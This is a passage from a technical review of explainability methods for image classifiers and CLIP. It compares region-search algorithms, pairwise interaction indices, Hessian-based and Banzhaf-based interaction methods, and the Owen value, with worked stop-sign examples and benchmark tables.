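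The two divided signs don't fit the main assumption, and neither does the single divided sign. The assumption also fits J poorly in general. In the earlier image with two identical whole signs, the first sign adds 0.80 to J and the second adds another 0.80, although it brings no new evidence. More generally, if every part contains at least two regions, touching all the parts can account for at most half of J(N). This is because each part can be split between two groups that together make up the whole image. Each group then touches every part, and with equal weights and a hidden image that scores 0, their scores add up to J(N) (author's derivation). Each further region may still add only a small amount, but together they must add a substantial one.

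### Half the runs, most of the score

The classification tests used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per model, divided into 50 regions. Each score cell gives insertion AUC, then deletion AUC.

| Model | Greedy | Runs | PhaseWin | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.8239 / 0.1388 | 1,736 | 0.7990 / 0.1625 | 872 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 0.6525 / 0.0650 | 1,737 | 0.5981 / 0.0674 | 951 |
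| ResNet-101 | 0.7926 / 0.1449 | 1,744 | 0.7672 / 0.1556 | 908 |

On CLIP ViT-L/14, PhaseWin keeps 97% of greedy search's insertion score with half the model runs. It loses more on the ResNet version of CLIP, about 8%.

Large failures in a minority of cases account for much of the average gap between the two searches. Gu and colleagues compared the searches on 27,000 cases, including misclassified photographs. Greedy search led by more than 0.10 on insertion in 13.1% of cases, and these supplied 53.7% of its total advantage. Without them, the average gap falls below 0.02. Gu and colleagues describe these cases as having unstable rankings, where a region's early gain is a poor predictor of its later contribution.

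The 13.1% is the share of cases with large gaps, though, not a direct measure of instability. Removing the cases where greedy search wins by most is bound to shrink the gap. The evidence that unstable rankings are the cause comes from the three cases with the largest gaps, where a coarser division let PhaseWin catch up. Gu and colleagues attribute these failures to the division, not the search. I don't find that fully convincing, because greedy search worked with the same division. Rescoring every region takes many model runs, but it can detect when a region suddenly becomes useful.

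### CoPAIR: trying coarse groups in pairs

The coarser division that fixed PhaseWin's failure suggested a different way to start the search. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need*, Gu and colleagues introduce two methods that first find a promising group of regions. Greedy search or PhaseWin can then start from that group and rank the remaining regions. Both methods score groups by v alone, which avoids the tie between AB and AC.

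CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into coarse groups. With 64 regions, it forms 16 groups, scores each one alone, and keeps the best 14. It then tests all 91 pairs among those 14 (a count calculated here from the published settings). CoPAIR keeps the best single group if that group scores at least 0.1 and the best pair beats it by less than 0.05. Otherwise it takes the pair. If the chosen candidate still scores below 0.1, CoPAIR adds one more coarse group.

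The chosen area usually contains regions that aren't needed, so CoPAIR ranks the area's regions greedily and keeps the shortest list that reaches 80% of the area's score. The rest go back into the search.

If the four half signs lay in four different coarse groups and nothing else mattered, all 16 groups would score 0 alone, and CoPAIR would drop two of them at random. It would lose both signs only if it dropped one half of each, a 1 in 30 chance (author's arithmetic). Otherwise, the pair test would find a complete sign. But if the model needed three separate pieces, every pair would score 0 and CoPAIR would again have to choose at random. CoPAIR assumes that interactions among three or more coarse groups are small.

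### TRACE: sampling groups of a fixed size

TRACE samples whole groups of exactly k regions instead of building one group step by step. It runs the model on each group and shifts later samples towards the regions that appear in the best ones. This is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed for optimisation problems in the 1990s.

Every region i has a weight θ_i, which starts at 0. To sample a group, TRACE adds random noise to each θ_i and takes the k regions with the highest totals. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to drawing regions one after another, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ_i). Each round has 32 samples. The best fifth, rounded up to seven, are the elites, and p_i is the share of elites that contain region i. TRACE smooths this share and updates the weight:

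q_i = 0.95 p_i + 0.05 k/n

new θ_i = 0.3 θ_i + 0.7 log(q_i / (1 − q_i))

After five rounds, TRACE returns the best group it has seen. That takes at most 160 runs, however many regions there are.

One round can be worked out by hand for the two divided signs, with k = 2 and only five samples, so there is one elite. If the samples are AC, BD, AB, AD and BC, the elite is AB, the only one that scores 1. A and B then have p = 1, which gives q = 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975 and log(0.975/0.025) = 3.66, so their new weights are 0.7 × 3.66 = 2.56. C and D have p = 0 and q = 0.025, so their weights become −2.56. The probability of sampling AB rises from 1 in 6 to 98% (author's arithmetic).

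Now suppose there are two elites, AB and CD. Every region appears in half of them, so every q is 0.5 and every weight stays at 0, even though both groups are perfect. Each weight applies to a single region, so the weights can't represent that A goes with B. This does no harm here, because TRACE also stores the best group itself.

The settings also leave a lot to chance in the first round. Seven elites of eight regions each have only 56 places for 64 regions. If the elites were no better than random, about 25 regions would appear in none of them, and in the next round each of those would have roughly a tenth of the sampling weight of a region that appeared once (author's arithmetic). A useful region can easily be among the 25, though smoothing keeps its sampling weight above zero.

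When a group gives no partial signal, TRACE depends on a sample happening to contain the whole group. With 64 regions and k = 8, a random sample contains a complete sign about 2.8% of the time, so 160 random samples would almost certainly include one. If the model needed three particular regions and gave no response to fewer, 160 random samples would find all three together only 19% of the time (author's arithmetic). Real models often respond a little to part of the evidence, and TRACE can follow that partial signal.

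### Results on ImageNet

Gu and colleagues used CoPAIR and TRACE to start a greedy search on photographs divided into 64 regions. On CLIP ViT-L/14, starting from TRACE raised the insertion AUC from 0.8431 to 0.8679. The CLIP ViT-L/14 row below comes from a smaller test on 100 photographs. Each cell gives insertion AUC, then deletion AUC.

| Model | Greedy alone | CoPAIR, then greedy | TRACE, then greedy |
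|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.8386 / 0.1081 | 0.8652 / 0.1245 | 0.8718 / 0.1197 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 0.6677 / 0.0462 | 0.7038 / 0.0746 | 0.6852 / 0.0718 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.8407 / 0.1301 | 0.8394 / 0.1451 | 0.8478 / 0.1420 |

Greedy search alone takes about 4,100 runs here, and the new starts reduce that by 9% to 17%. These counts aren't comparable with PhaseWin's earlier figures, which were measured with fewer regions. A good start can matter more when PhaseWin ranks the regions. On CLIP ResNet-101, CoPAIR raised PhaseWin's insertion score from 0.5691 to 0.6688, level with greedy search alone, using about 1,670 runs.

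Insertion improves in five of the six comparisons, but deletion gets worse in all six, by between 9% and 61% (author's arithmetic). A change of score could explain part of this. The greedy search uses about two runs for each of its 2,080 groups, which suggests it maximises the two-sided score, while TRACE and CoPAIR choose their starting groups by v alone. Requiring a starting group only to be sufficient should help insertion and may well hurt deletion. A greedy search on v, without a special starting group, would show how much of the gain comes from searching for whole groups. The score probably doesn't explain everything, because Chen and colleagues found that LiMA did worse on insertion without its collaboration term.

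Gu and colleagues found that fixing a few regions in advance doesn't help by itself. Starting from a random group of regions lowered the insertion score to about 0.826 on the 100 photographs. One round of TRACE gave 0.8456, three gave 0.8632, and five gave 0.8718. Increasing to eight rounds, or doubling the samples per round, added less than 0.002.

CoPAIR beats TRACE on CLIP ResNet-101. Gu and colleagues suggest that coarse groups suit this convolutional network because it matches broad areas to text. That may be right, but TRACE does better on the ordinary ResNet-101, which is also convolutional.

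### What the recovery analysis covers

TRACE comes with a calculation of how likely it is to find a good group. If each sample in round r has a probability p_r of reaching 80% of the best possible score, then the chance that at least one sample does so is

1 − Π_r (1 − p_r)³²

With p_r fixed at 0.5%, five rounds succeed 55% of the time. If the update multiplies the odds by 1.5 after each round, the success rate rises to 88%.

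The arithmetic is correct, but Gu and colleagues assume both the 0.5% and the 1.5. The 1.5 matters more because it represents the claim that the updates work. When AB and CD were both elites, the odds didn't change. Measuring p_r would be difficult for groups of eight, but an exhaustive search over groups of three in a coarser division would give a real comparison.

The more detailed version of the analysis adopts PhaseWin's model of an image as a set of parts, and assumes that touching more parts never lowers the main component of the score. A distracting object violates this assumption. The analysis allows parts to work together, but the estimated chance of success falls quickly as more parts become necessary. If the necessary parts start with a combined 5% of the sampling weight, the estimate is 75% for two parts and 9.8% for three. Gu and colleagues therefore claim only that the result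 is the best group observed.

### Several correct answers

Even a perfect search could correctly return AB on one run and CD on the next. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) had already based a method, Structured Attention Graphs, on this observation. The method searches for minimal sufficient explanations, which are groups of regions that keep at least 90% of the model's confidence in the full image and contain no smaller group that does.

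Their beam search divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and ranks the patches with an ordinary heat map. It starts with the w highest-ranked patches as separate groups. In each round, it extends every group in 15 ways, using the highest-ranked patches that the group doesn't yet contain. It then runs the model on all the extended groups and keeps the w best. With a width w of three or more, it would find both divided signs, because it doesn't depend on a single first choice. It can still miss a group if the heat map ranks the necessary patches too low.

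With the VGG network, about 80% of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set had a sufficient group of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image. Groups of that size taken from the heat maps of Grad-CAM or of I-GOS, which optimises a mask, were sufficient for only about half the photographs.

The published figures conflict on how often a photograph has several such groups. For the widest beam, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 groups with no patch in common, and give two as the most frequent number. But in their breakdown by number of groups, 79% of images have exactly one and only 18% have two or more. Both sets show that some photographs have several separate groups, but only the first supports the claim that this is typical. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applied the same search and threshold to SLIC superpixels, blurring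 the rest of the image, and again looked for as many groups per image as possible.

Listing the minimal sufficient groups gives information that a score per region can't. The model of the two divided signs follows the rule "A and B, or C and D". Another model might follow "A or B, and C or D", which requires one region from each sign. All four regions have a Shapley value of 0.25 in both models, and each group has the same J in both (author's derivation). But the minimal sufficient groups are AB and CD in the first model, and AC, AD, BC and BD in the second.

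A Structured Attention Graph shows this as a diagram. Each minimal group is at the top of a branch, and below it are the groups left after removing one patch, with the model's confidence in each. In one study, 100 participants saw two partly covered versions of an image and predicted which one the model would classify with more confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86% on images with several explanations, while Grad-CAM and I-GOS maps made no significant difference.

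The choice of a 90% threshold can change which regions are included in the explanation. The full image of the single sign and pole scores 0.90, so a sufficient group must score at least 0.81. The whole sign scores 0.80, so the explanation also includes the pole. At an 85% threshold, the sign alone would be enough (author's arithmetic). *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a related definition for pixels, based on preserving the classification instead of a share of the confidence.

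J also measures necessity as well as sufficiency. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls an explanation complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. For the two divided signs, AB is sufficient but not necessary, because hiding it changes nothing. The smallest complete groups have three regions, such as A, B and C, and these are exactly the groups of three to which J gave its highest score, 2. The highest scores therefore show which groups of three are complete, but not which halves form a sign.

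### Choosing an ordering or a group

A full ordering of the regions is useful for drawing insertion and deletion curves or comparing explanations at many sizes. Plain greedy search avoids PhaseWin's occasional large failures, but PhaseWin halves the computation, which matters when there are thousands of photographs. Starting from TRACE or CoPAIR makes sense when recovering the model's response early matters more than deletion.

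Searching for a fixed-size group is a more direct way to find a small part of the image that is enough for the model's decision than ordering all the regions. TRACE needs at most 160 model runs to do this, compared with about 4,100 for a full greedy ordering of 64 regions. Its masks can also be used directly to correct answers from vision-language models, as a later section explains.

The analyst has to choose k in advance, and the choice affects which regions are found as well as how many. On the 100 photographs, Gu and colleagues compared the group found with k = 4 to the first four regions of the group found with k = 8. The two sets shared fewer than two regions on average. This could mean that the best small group isn't part of the best larger one, or that several groups are about equally good and TRACE happened to find different ones. Repeating the search at the same k with different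 random samples would distinguish between these explanations.

A sensible procedure is to run TRACE with k at 4, 8 and 12, and keep the smallest group that reaches a threshold chosen beforehand. Removing its regions one at a time then shows whether any of them is unnecessary, and takes at most 12 runs per pass. One further run, with only the group hidden, shows whether the model's response persists without it. If it does, the image contains other evidence, and the analyst can keep the first group hidden while searching the rest for a second. The report should then list both groups with their values instead of merging them into one map.

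The first scan of a greedy search may show that single regions are uninformative. If every region has a solo score and a leave-out effect close to 0, but the full image scores high, the first choices in the ranking are based on noise. For 64 regions, testing all 2,016 pairs by v takes about half as many runs as the two-sided greedy search and finds any pair that is sufficient by itself.

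## Measuring the interaction between regions directly

Neither Shapley values nor J could separate the two models in the previous section, "A and B, or C and D" and "A or B, and C or D", but measuring the interactions does. In the first model, the average interaction is +0.67 between A and B and −0.33 between A and C. In the second, the figures are −0.67 and +0.33 (author's arithmetic). The sign shows whether two regions need each other or can substitute for each other, which a search for a good group doesn't reveal.

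### Three ways to average over contexts

Every pairwise index starts from Δ(i, j | S), the interaction between regions i and j when the regions in S are already visible. This interaction changes with S, so an index has to average it over different choices of S. The three common indices all average over every group that contains neither i nor j, but they weight the groups differently.

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens derived from a set of axioms in 1999, is

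I(i, j) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ(i, j | S)

It gives every context size the same total weight and divides that weight equally among the contexts of that size. For the stop sign, this gives the simple average from the first section, which is 0.60 for the two halves (0.70 without the pole, 0.50 with it) and −0.10 for half the sign and the pole.

In their study of misclassified images, Sumiyasu and colleagues define the same quantity differently. They merge the two regions, compute the Shapley value of the result, and subtract each region's Shapley value in a game without the other. The merged sign has a Shapley value of 0.70, and each half has a value of 0.05 when the other is hidden, so the result is again 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60 (author's arithmetic).

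The Shapley-Taylor index, which Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal published in 2020, favours small contexts. For pairs it is

T(i, j) = (2/n) Σ_S Δ(i, j | S) / C(n − 1, |S|)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each single region keeps only its solo score, and the pairs share everything else.

In the weighted Banzhaf index, every other region is visible with probability p, independently of the rest:

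B_p(i, j) = Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − |S| − 2) · Δ(i, j | S)

With p at 0.5, all contexts count equally. A higher p favours contexts in which most of the image is visible.

Harsanyi dividends make the differences easier to compare. Each index gives a pair a share of the dividend of every group that contains it, and the share depends on t, the number of regions in that group (author's arithmetic for the stop sign):

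| Index | Share of a group's dividend | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1 / (t − 1) | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 / (t(t − 1)) | 0.633 | −0.067 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.3 | p^(t − 2) | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | p^(t − 2) | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | p^(t − 2) | 0.56 | −0.14 |

The Shapley-Taylor scores for single regions and pairs add up to 0.90, the value of the full image, so they suit an analyst who wants to divide the whole response. The scores from the other two indices don't add up to the full image's value. Shapley values and Shapley interactions together come to 1.30 here, because each Shapley value already includes part of the interactions.

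The indices nearly agree when there are only three regions, but they can differ greatly when an effect depends on many regions at once. Suppose a model's response is 1 when ten particular regions are all visible and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction of any two of them is 1/9, or 0.11. The Banzhaf interaction is 0.06 at p = 0.7 and only 0.004 at p = 0.5, because a random half of the image almost never contains the other eight (author's arithmetic). An analyst who used Banzhaf interactions at p = 0.5 could miss this effect. None of the three indices would show that the effect requires ten regions, because they all measure interactions between pairs.

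### The cost, and how to reduce it

Computing the exact interaction index for a single pair of regions requires running the model on all 2ⁿ versions of the image, where n is the number of regions. For 20 regions, that is about a million runs, but the same runs also give the index for every other pair.

Sampling avoids this by drawing random contexts and running the model four times for each. Sumiyasu and colleagues divided each image into 16 × 16 patches, chose 200 pairs of nearby patches, and drew 100 contexts per pair at each of 13 context sizes. The smallest and largest sizes have only one context per pair, so the total is about 880,000 runs per image (author's arithmetic). Sampling is practical for testing a few pairs that an analyst already suspects of interacting, but not for surveying every pair.

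Regression gets more from each run. It fits a formula with a constant, a term for each region and a term for each pair to the model's responses on randomly masked images:

v(S) ≈ e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij

The sums cover the regions and pairs inside S. If the masks show each region with probability p, the best-fitting pair terms e_ij are exactly the weighted Banzhaf interactions. For 49 regions the formula has 1,226 coefficients, so fitting it takes at least that many runs, and in practice several times more. But every run helps estimate all 1,176 pair terms.

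Fitting the formula to all eight versions of the stop-sign image at p = 0.5 gives an interaction of 0.60 between A and B and −0.10 between either half and the pole. Every prediction is within 0.025 of the model's actual score, and the remaining error comes from the three-way effect, which pair terms cannot represent. The linear fit from the start of the report, which had no pair terms, was off by 0.225 for the whole sign without the pole (author's arithmetic).

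After a search finds a small group of regions, the interactions within it can also be computed exactly with few model runs. A group of eight regions has only 256 subgroups, so 256 runs with the rest of the image hidden give every dividend and interaction inside the group, including interactions among three or more regions. Another 256 runs with the rest visible show whether the interactions depend on the surroundings.

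### H-Sets: finding pairs from the curvature of the model

*H-Sets*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, looks for interactions between individual colour values instead of whole patches. A standard 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 such values, which form about 11 billion pairs (author's arithmetic). Masking each pair is infeasible, so the method uses derivatives.

The second derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j measures how the effect of changing x_i depends on x_j, where f is the model's score for the class before softmax. It is zero if the two inputs contribute independently. The table of all these derivatives is the Hessian. The method never computes the whole table, only the rows it needs, in five steps:

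1. SAM divides the image into segments, and integrated gradients score every input separately.
2. The highest-scoring input in a segment becomes the seed of a set.
3. The method computes the seed's row of the Hessian and adds every input whose second derivative with the seed exceeds 0.5.
4. If the set still has room, the search continues from the new members. A set holds at most 2,000 inputs on ImageNet and 3,000 on the CUB bird photographs.
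5. The method moves to a seed in another segment and repeats the process until it has five sets.

SAM only guides the grouping and doesn't affect the derivatives themselves.

Sets are grown from pairs because, when many inputs interact in a function, all the smaller combinations of those inputs interact too, but the reverse doesn't hold. In f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, a set grown from x₂ includes both x₁ and x₃, although x₁ and x₃ don't interact with each other. A set can therefore be a chain of pairs instead of a single joint effect.

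The next stage, IDG-Vis, scores each set. It draws random subsets of the set and, for each one, moves along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. At each point on the path, it measures how steeply the model's score changes in the direction of that subset, ignoring the sign. It averages these slopes along the path, then adds up the averages across subsets.

*H-Sets* describes this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but a dividend adds some subgroups and subtracts others, while the published formula only adds. For two inputs that go from 0 to 1, using each non-empty subset once, IDG-Vis gives the same score of 1.71 to f = x₁x₂, where the whole effect is joint, and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, where none of it is (author's arithmetic). The score therefore shows that a set matters to the model, but not that its members work together, so any evidence of interaction has to come from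 the Hessian.

### Its results, and what produces them

The main test, ROAD, removes the highest-ranked inputs first and fills the gaps with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings. A larger fall in the model's output gives a higher score. Each score below is an average over 1,000 correctly classified images. Archipelago is an earlier method that finds interacting superpixels, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT score inputs one at a time.

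| Images and model | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.431 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.224 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.348 | 0.37 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.566 | 0.65 |
| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.437 | 0.63 |
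| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.584 | 0.65 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.448 | 0.60 |

The method beats the other interaction methods in every row, though often only slightly. DeepLIFT, which ignores interactions, does better on two of the four ImageNet models. The DeepLIFT results appear in the supplement to *H-Sets* but not in the main comparison.

The researchers also report very sparse maps, with a Gini index of 0.94 to 0.98 on ImageNet, where 1 means that all the importance lies in one input. Most of this sparsity follows from the limit on set size. Five full sets of 2,000 cover 6.6% of the inputs, and spreading importance evenly over those inputs would give a Gini index of 0.93. The same calculation for limits of 250, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 gives 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.83 (author's arithmetic), compared with measured values of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.85 on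 MobileNet.

Changing one setting at a time suggests which parts of the method matter. Moving the Hessian threshold between 0.1 and 0.8 barely affects the ROAD score on MobileNet, which stays between 0.37 and 0.41. The seeds come from integrated gradients, and replacing them with random seeds lowers the score on every model, from 0.26 to 0.17 on ResNet with ImageNet and from 0.65 to 0.50 on VGG with birds. A good part of the faithfulness therefore comes from an ordinary score for single inputs. One could test what the Hessian adds by keeping the original seeds and filling each set with their nearest neighbours instead.

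On ImageNet, the method takes from 16 seconds per image on ResNet to 46 on MobileNet, compared with 10 to 21 seconds for MoXI and at most 0.25 for integrated gradients. The running time depends heavily on the number of sets. For VGG on bird photographs, it rises from 15.8 seconds with one set to 35.6 with nine, although one set is about as faithful as five (0.66 against 0.65).

### What a second derivative can miss

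The connection between the Hessian and masking is exact for a smooth model. The interaction Δ(i, j | S) is the second derivative added up over every combination of values between the baseline and the image:

Δ(i, j | S) = ∫∫ (∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j) dx_i dx_j

The other inputs stay fixed, either at their real values or at the baseline. *H-Sets* takes the second derivative only at the original image, so it doesn't measure curvature elsewhere.

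This is a serious problem for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x_A + x_B − 1), where x_A and x_B represent the two halves of a sign and each is 0 when hidden and 1 when visible. The unit outputs 1 when both halves are visible and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1 and accounts for the whole response. On the full image, however, the unit is in its linear range, so the second derivative is 0.

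To get any curvature, the researchers replace ReLU with a smooth approximation that bends near the threshold. With the smoothing value they use in their plots, 0.001, the second derivative in this example is still only about 0.001 (author's arithmetic), far below the cut-off of 0.5. They recognise that the Hessian understates interactions where the function is flat, so they don't use it for scoring, but they do use it for detection, and a pair missed at that stage is never scored.

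The sign of the second derivative can also mislead. The method keeps only positive second derivatives, which are supposed to indicate synergy. In f = x₁x₂ the second derivative is 1 everywhere, but with the baseline (2, 0) the interaction is −1, as the section on baselines showed. The same reversal happens in any image where one of the two inputs is brighter than the baseline and the other is darker. Even when the derivative has the right sign, the method can't detect redundancy, such as that between two identical signs in an image, because it drops negative values.

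A large entry in the Hessian is a reason to test a pair of regions, but a pair with a small entry may still interact. Hiding the two regions separately and together takes four model runs and measures the interaction over the whole range. The Hessian method also needs access to gradients, and the researchers say that adapting it to Vision Transformers isn't straightforward.

### FIXLIP: image patches and words together

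CLIP and similar models score how well an image matches a caption, so the parts that interact can include words as well as patches. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIXLIP for these models. FIXLIP treats every image patch and every text token (a word or part of a word) as a region, takes the similarity score as v, and fits the regression formula with pair terms. In one of the paper's examples, the strongest interaction linked the token "doll" to an image patch that read "dollar". A heat map would have marked that patch as important without showing which word it matched.

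FIXLIP uses Banzhaf weights for two reasons. First, setting p above 0.5 keeps most of each input visible, so fewer of the masked images and captions are unlike the model's training data. Second, Banzhaf weights make the masks for the image and the caption independent. CLIP encodes the two separately before comparing them, so FIXLIP can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, then compare every image with every caption to get a million similarity scores from 2,000 encodings. It is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split between image and caption in this way.

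A million scores from 2,000 encodings carry less information than a million independent scores, because each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove bounds on how much information is lost. For a given set of coefficients, the estimate of the fitting error is at least as precise as one from 500 independent samples and at most as precise as one from a million (author's arithmetic from their bounds). In their timings, the shortcut made the model runs over 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster.

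The number of pairs is still a problem. An image with 196 patches and a 30-token caption form 25,425 pairs. To reduce this number, FIXLIP either scores tokens individually and fits interactions only among the top 72, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or fits only the 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a caption token. Keeping the top 72 brings back the weakness of individual scores, since half a stop sign might score too low on its own to be included.

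### FIXLIP against heat maps

Baniecki and colleagues tested CLIP on the 1,000 image–caption pairs to which it gave the highest similarity in MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. FIXLIP produced better insertion and deletion curves than GAME and Grad-ECLIP, which give one score per token, and than XCLIP, which gives only interactions between patches and words. It also found tokens whose removal raised the similarity. As expected, setting p to 0.7 gave better curves while at least half the input was visible, and 0.3 gave better curves below that.

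They also masked inputs at random and checked whether each explanation ranked the masked inputs in the same order as the model did. The rank correlation for the competing methods was only about 0.5. FIXLIP did better, but it has an advantage here because it fits its coefficients to random masks of the same kind.

For ImageNet they designed a pointing game. They joined four photographs into one image, wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects, and measured how much of the explanation's weight was correct. Positive weight between a word and its own photograph counts as correct, as does negative weight between a word and another photograph. The scores for the smaller CLIP model are:

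| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIXLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIXLIP, Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIXLIP, Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The large gaps on the right arise mostly because a heat map gives each patch one score, regardless of the word. In an image with four named objects, a high score on a patch of banana is right for "banana" but wrong for the other three words, so even the best heat map gets only about a quarter of the weight right. The single-object column is a fairer comparison, and there FIXLIP leads Shapley values by 0.11 to 0.13. XCLIP does best when there are several objects, probably because it fits only patch–word pairs, which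 are all the game measures.

On a CLIP model with smaller patches, the Banzhaf version with p = 0.5 scored highest, at 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for Shapley interactions. The choice of index made only a small difference in this test, and no index was best on both models.

Interactions between patches and words are also almost inevitable in this kind of model. If the image's features were a sum over its patches and the caption's features a sum over its words, multiplying the two would make the whole similarity score a sum of patch–word interactions, even though no patch affected any other (author's derivation, ignoring the scaling of the features). Evidence that regions of an image work together therefore has to come from the interactions between patches.

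### How often regions interact

No published figure gives the share of images, or of pairs of regions, with a meaningful joint effect. The closest evidence comes from Sumiyasu and colleagues, who sampled interactions in 50 ImageNet photographs per condition and used log-odds for v. On correctly classified photographs with no other patch visible, the middle half of the sampled interactions was entirely positive for Swin-T, a Vision Transformer, so at least three-quarters of them raised the score. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the middle half included both positive and negative values.

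These figures can't be extended to all pairs, because the two patches were always close together. A boundary through a single object can produce positive interactions between neighbours, as it did for the stop sign. The researchers also set no minimum size for an interaction, so the three-quarters includes negligible ones.

In all four models tested, interactions were strongest in absolute value when very few or nearly all of the other patches were visible. With 256 patches, Banzhaf interactions at p = 0.5 are estimated almost entirely from contexts with between 100 and 150 patches visible (author's arithmetic), where the interactions were weaker. Sampling at a low and a high p as well would cover more of the range.

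The pattern of interactions behind a wrong answer depends on what caused the error. When ResNet-18 misclassified an ordinary photograph, its interactions looked much like those behind its correct answers. In Swin-T, interactions differed most between correct and wrong answers when no other patch was visible. They tended to be positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. DeiT-Ti, another Vision Transformer, showed no clear difference, so this isn't a general property of transformers.

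On adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause an error, ResNet-18 showed strongly negative interactions when most of the image was visible. Fog weakened the interactions on both ResNet-18 and Swin-T when little of the image was visible. Sumiyasu and colleagues conclude that fog breaks up local cooperation between pixels, while adversarial changes replace useful cooperation with spurious cooperation. The interactions changed along with the answers, but the measurements don't show that this change caused the errors.

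Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between single pixels in Vision Transformers on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). Nearby pixels interacted more than distant ones. Pixels close to an object's edge interacted least with their neighbours, and edge pixels interacted more with nearby parts of the object than with the nearby background. This suggests that interactions follow the layout of objects, at least over short distances.

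Singhvi and colleagues call their measure a Shapley-Taylor index, but they use a simpler formula. It compares the model's outputs with neither pixel hidden, each hidden alone and both hidden, so it measures the interaction only when the rest of the image is visible. It also discards whether the interaction is positive or negative. In the stop sign example, it would give 0.56 for the two halves of the sign and 0.22 for half the sign and the pole (author's arithmetic), without showing that one pair has synergy and the other overlaps.

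Chen and colleagues counted jumps above 0.5 in LiMA's rankings across many more images, but, as they warn, this count is not a formal test of synergy. It includes jumps caused by a single strong region, and it can miss joint effects. For example, three regions that together raise the response by 0.4 produce no jump above 0.5.

To estimate directly how common joint effects are, a study would need to draw pairs of regions at random from the whole image, at several distances and context sizes, measure v in log-odds, and set a minimum effect size in advance. With 100 pairs per image and 20 contexts per pair, this would take 8,000 model runs per image (author's arithmetic), about twice as many as a full greedy ordering of 64 regions.

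## Giving credit to predefined and nested groups

Sometimes an analyst already knows the groups and doesn't need to search for them. A radiologist may want one score for a tumour and another for the tissue around it, and software can outline the objects in a photograph before the model runs. The attribution method divides the model's response among these fixed groups, then divides each group's credit among its regions.

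### The Owen value

The Owen value, published by Guillermo Owen in 1977, is the standard method for predefined groups. The Shapley value averages a region's marginal gain over every order in which the regions could appear. The Owen value averages only over the orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively, so when a region appears, every other group is either fully visible or fully hidden.

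With the groups {A, B} and {C}, four of the six orders remain: ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. A adds 0.05, 0.75, 0.05 and 0.55, an average of 0.35. As a formula, for a region i in a group of g regions, when there are m groups in all:

Ω(i) = Σ_H Σ_S [v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S)] / [m · C(m − 1, h) · g · C(g − 1, |S|)]

H runs over every combination of the other groups, h is the number of groups in H, and S runs over the subsets of i's own group that don't contain i. C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The stop-sign example gives (author's arithmetic):

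| Groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| {A, B} and {C} | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| {A, C} and {B} | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the two halves of the sign together get 0.70, as the sign did when it was a single region, instead of 0.667. In the third row, A gets more than B, although the two are interchangeable in the model.

Both differences come from a single dividend, the −0.20 that appears when all three regions are visible. The Owen value splits each dividend equally among the groups it involves, then splits each group's share equally among the members involved. Without groups, A and B together receive two-thirds of the −0.20. If they form a group, they together receive half. If A is grouped with the pole instead, B receives half and A receives a quarter.

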